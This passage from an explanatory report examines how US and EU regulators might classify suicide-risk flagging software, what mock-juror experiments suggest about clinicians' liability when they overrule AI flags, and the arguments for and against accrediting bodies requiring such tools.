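None of the FDA's examples mentions suicide. The closest is software that searches a patient's information for signs of a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and alerts a professional, which the FDA counts as a device. A flag for imminent suicide risk has the same purpose and urgency, so the FDA would probably count it as a device too.

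It is less clear whether the FDA would regulate a score for the next 30 days. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules against software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease, if a single estimate is the only clinically appropriate output and the software meets the other criteria. It does intend to regulate the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It would not regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, but it would regulate one that uses near-real-time measurements to prompt an immediate response. Vanderbilt's 30-day score falls between these examples, but it is more like the unregulated tools because it prompted a conversation during a routine appointment.

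Such a score would still have to meet the fourth criterion. In one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device even though the decision isn't urgent, because it doesn't show clinicians the information it used or the main factors behind its advice. A suicide-risk model with 650 predictors would need a much better explanation than a "high risk" label.

The FDA counts software that diagnoses bronchitis from coughs or spoken sentences as a medical device, so a tool that detected suicide risk from the sound of hotline callers' voices would probably be one too.

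The exemption covers only software for health professionals. Crisis line volunteers, school staff and many company reviewers are not health professionals, but their software is a device only if it has a medical purpose. A company that presents its flags as a safety feature could argue that they have no such purpose.

The table gives a likely reading of both sets of rules. Neither the Commission nor the FDA has ruled on these cases in its guidance.

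| Software | High-risk under the AI Act? | Medical device in the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks messages in a crisis line's queue | Probably, if the line counts as an emergency service | Only if it has a medical purpose |
| Flags urgent messages to a clinic | Unclear, because a clinic's chat may not be an emergency channel | Probably, because the decision is urgent |
| Scores 30-day risk from health records | Probably not as emergency triage, but possibly as a medical device | May avoid FDA enforcement if clinicians can check its basis |
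| Leads a chatbot company to alert a user's friend | Probably not, because a friend is not an emergency service | Only if it has a medical purpose |

In Europe, adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a supplier from the high-risk rules, but in the United States, software can avoid device regulation if a professional has the time and information to make an independent judgment. A crisis specialist usually has neither, so crisis triage software is least likely to qualify for the US exemption where careful review is most needed.

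### Mock jurors and the radiologist who disagreed with AI

The sources on crisis flags include no court decision that settles whether a clinician is to blame for closing a flag, which is a separate question from how regulators classify the software. However, researchers have tested how potential jurors judge a radiologist in a similar position.

In an experiment published in May 2025, American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The researchers varied whether AI had also read the scan and whether it had found the problem. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, half of the participants sided with the patient suing the radiologist, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, about 73% did, according to AZmed, a company that sells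 AI for radiology.

Jurors were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. Among participants who read that both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, only a third of those who also saw the AI's false omission rate (the share of its "normal" results that were wrong) sided with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who were given error rates also judged radiologists less harshly when the AI had contradicted them.

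A later experiment tested whether the order of the work matters. According to Penn State, 282 participants acting as jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version, he read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, he read it both before and after seeing the flag. Nearly 75% of participants thought he had failed in his duty of care after one reading, compared with 53% after two. The second version added a reading as well as changing the order, so the result can't show which change made the difference. It does suggest that hiding a score until reviewers have recorded a first impression could protect them legally as well as improve their judgement.

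These results give a clinician a selfish reason not to close flags. If real juries behave like these participants, the increase from 50% to 73% makes her about 46% more likely to lose in court over a missed crisis. If she therefore treats a missed crisis as 46% worse than before, her threshold for sending the police would fall from a one-in-three chance of a crisis to about one in four. The extra visits would not be for the patients' benefit, and for patients right at the threshold, there would be three needless visits for every real crisis instead of two.

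The fear of liability in the Boston focus groups suggests that clinicians already think this way to some extent.

### Why psychiatry may be different

An expert witness can show the court a brain bleed on the scan the radiologist read, but a later suicide attempt doesn't prove that a patient was in danger on the day a clinician closed the patient's flag. The clinician's lawyer could also tell the jury that most flags from record-based models are false. That second argument would be weaker at Cerebral, where most flags were true.

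The family would normally also have to show that closing the flag caused the death. Doctors can often treat a bleed found in time, but the studies of REACH VET couldn't show that contacting high-risk patients prevents deaths.

Acting on a false flag also carries legal risks. A radiologist who wrongly trusts the AI may order an unnecessary scan, but a psychiatrist may detain someone who was never in danger, and that person may have a legal claim. Both experiments were about a missed diagnosis, so they can't show how jurors would weigh a needless detention against a death.

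Some differences from radiology work against the clinician. If the night-shift worker died, the jury would hear his last message, and "After tonight I'm done" would sound far clearer to people who knew the outcome than it did at ten in the evening. The clinician could also have asked him what he meant, whereas a radiologist can't question a scan. Jurors may be harder on someone who closed a flag without calling. The penalty seen in radiology therefore seems more likely to apply to flags based on messages than to those based on record-derived scores.

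Participants in both experiments judged a short written case. A real jury hears expert witnesses from both sides and discusses the evidence, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a clinician would lose at trial.

### Should accrediting bodies require the software?

Clinicians would have less choice about receiving flags if hospitals needed the software to keep their accreditation. Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* sets out the arguments for and against such a requirement, which was the topic of a 2026 debating competition for American trainee psychiatrists. These are arguments that debaters might make, not the positions of professional bodies.

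Supporters of requiring hospitals to use the software point out that nearly half of the people who die by suicide see a health care provider in the month before. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, already requires validated suicide screening, and supporters think software would do this more accurately. They also say that clinicians often claim to have reviewed a patient's record more thoroughly than they have, while software can search all of it. A requirement might also lead hospitals to replace outdated record systems.

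They also argue that bias is easier to find and correct in software than in people. They cite a 2019 study in which Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial program that used health care costs to measure how ill patients were. The program underestimated the needs of people who used less care, and it improved once the measure was based on patients' actual conditions.

Few emergency doctors have time to read years of notes, so the point about records is a good argument for a tool that finds a past suicide attempt and shows it to the doctor. Such a tool doesn't have to include a risk score. The accuracy gain that supporters cite came from models at Mass General Brigham that depended on clinicians' structured interviews, so a hospital would have to carry out those interviews before it could expect the same gain.

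Opponents reply that up to 21% of medical records contain errors, and that a wrong entry could permanently mark a patient as high risk. They point out that REACH VET worked with outpatients whom staff could follow up, while emergency doctors mainly have to decide quickly whether to admit someone. They cite a 2025 study in which primary care physicians changed their treatment recommendations in nearly two-thirds of the cases where AI disagreed with them, sometimes inappropriately. They also report that clinicians required to use risk scores start clicking through the warnings within 30 days.

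Their warning that AI hallucinates "up to 94% of the time" should carry no weight, because the source is an article about how AI search tools cite the news. A model that calculates a probability from diagnoses and past visits can be badly wrong, but it doesn't produce false references.

The opponents' legal argument is more serious. They expect clinicians to take on extra responsibility each time they dismiss a required warning, while the software's makers escape blame. They cite no case or statute for this, but the experiments with mock jurors make it plausible. A requirement could also expose hospitals that don't comply to liability, because a family might argue that any competent hospital would have had the software.

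Opponents want randomised trials in emergency departments to show that the software reduces attempts or deaths before anyone makes it compulsory. This is realistic for attempts. At the 2.4% attempt rate in Mass General Brigham's emergency departments, a trial would need about 9,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction, and more if it randomised whole hospitals. A trial to detect a reduction in deaths would need many times more patients, so accrediting bodies that waited for one might never decide whether to require the software.
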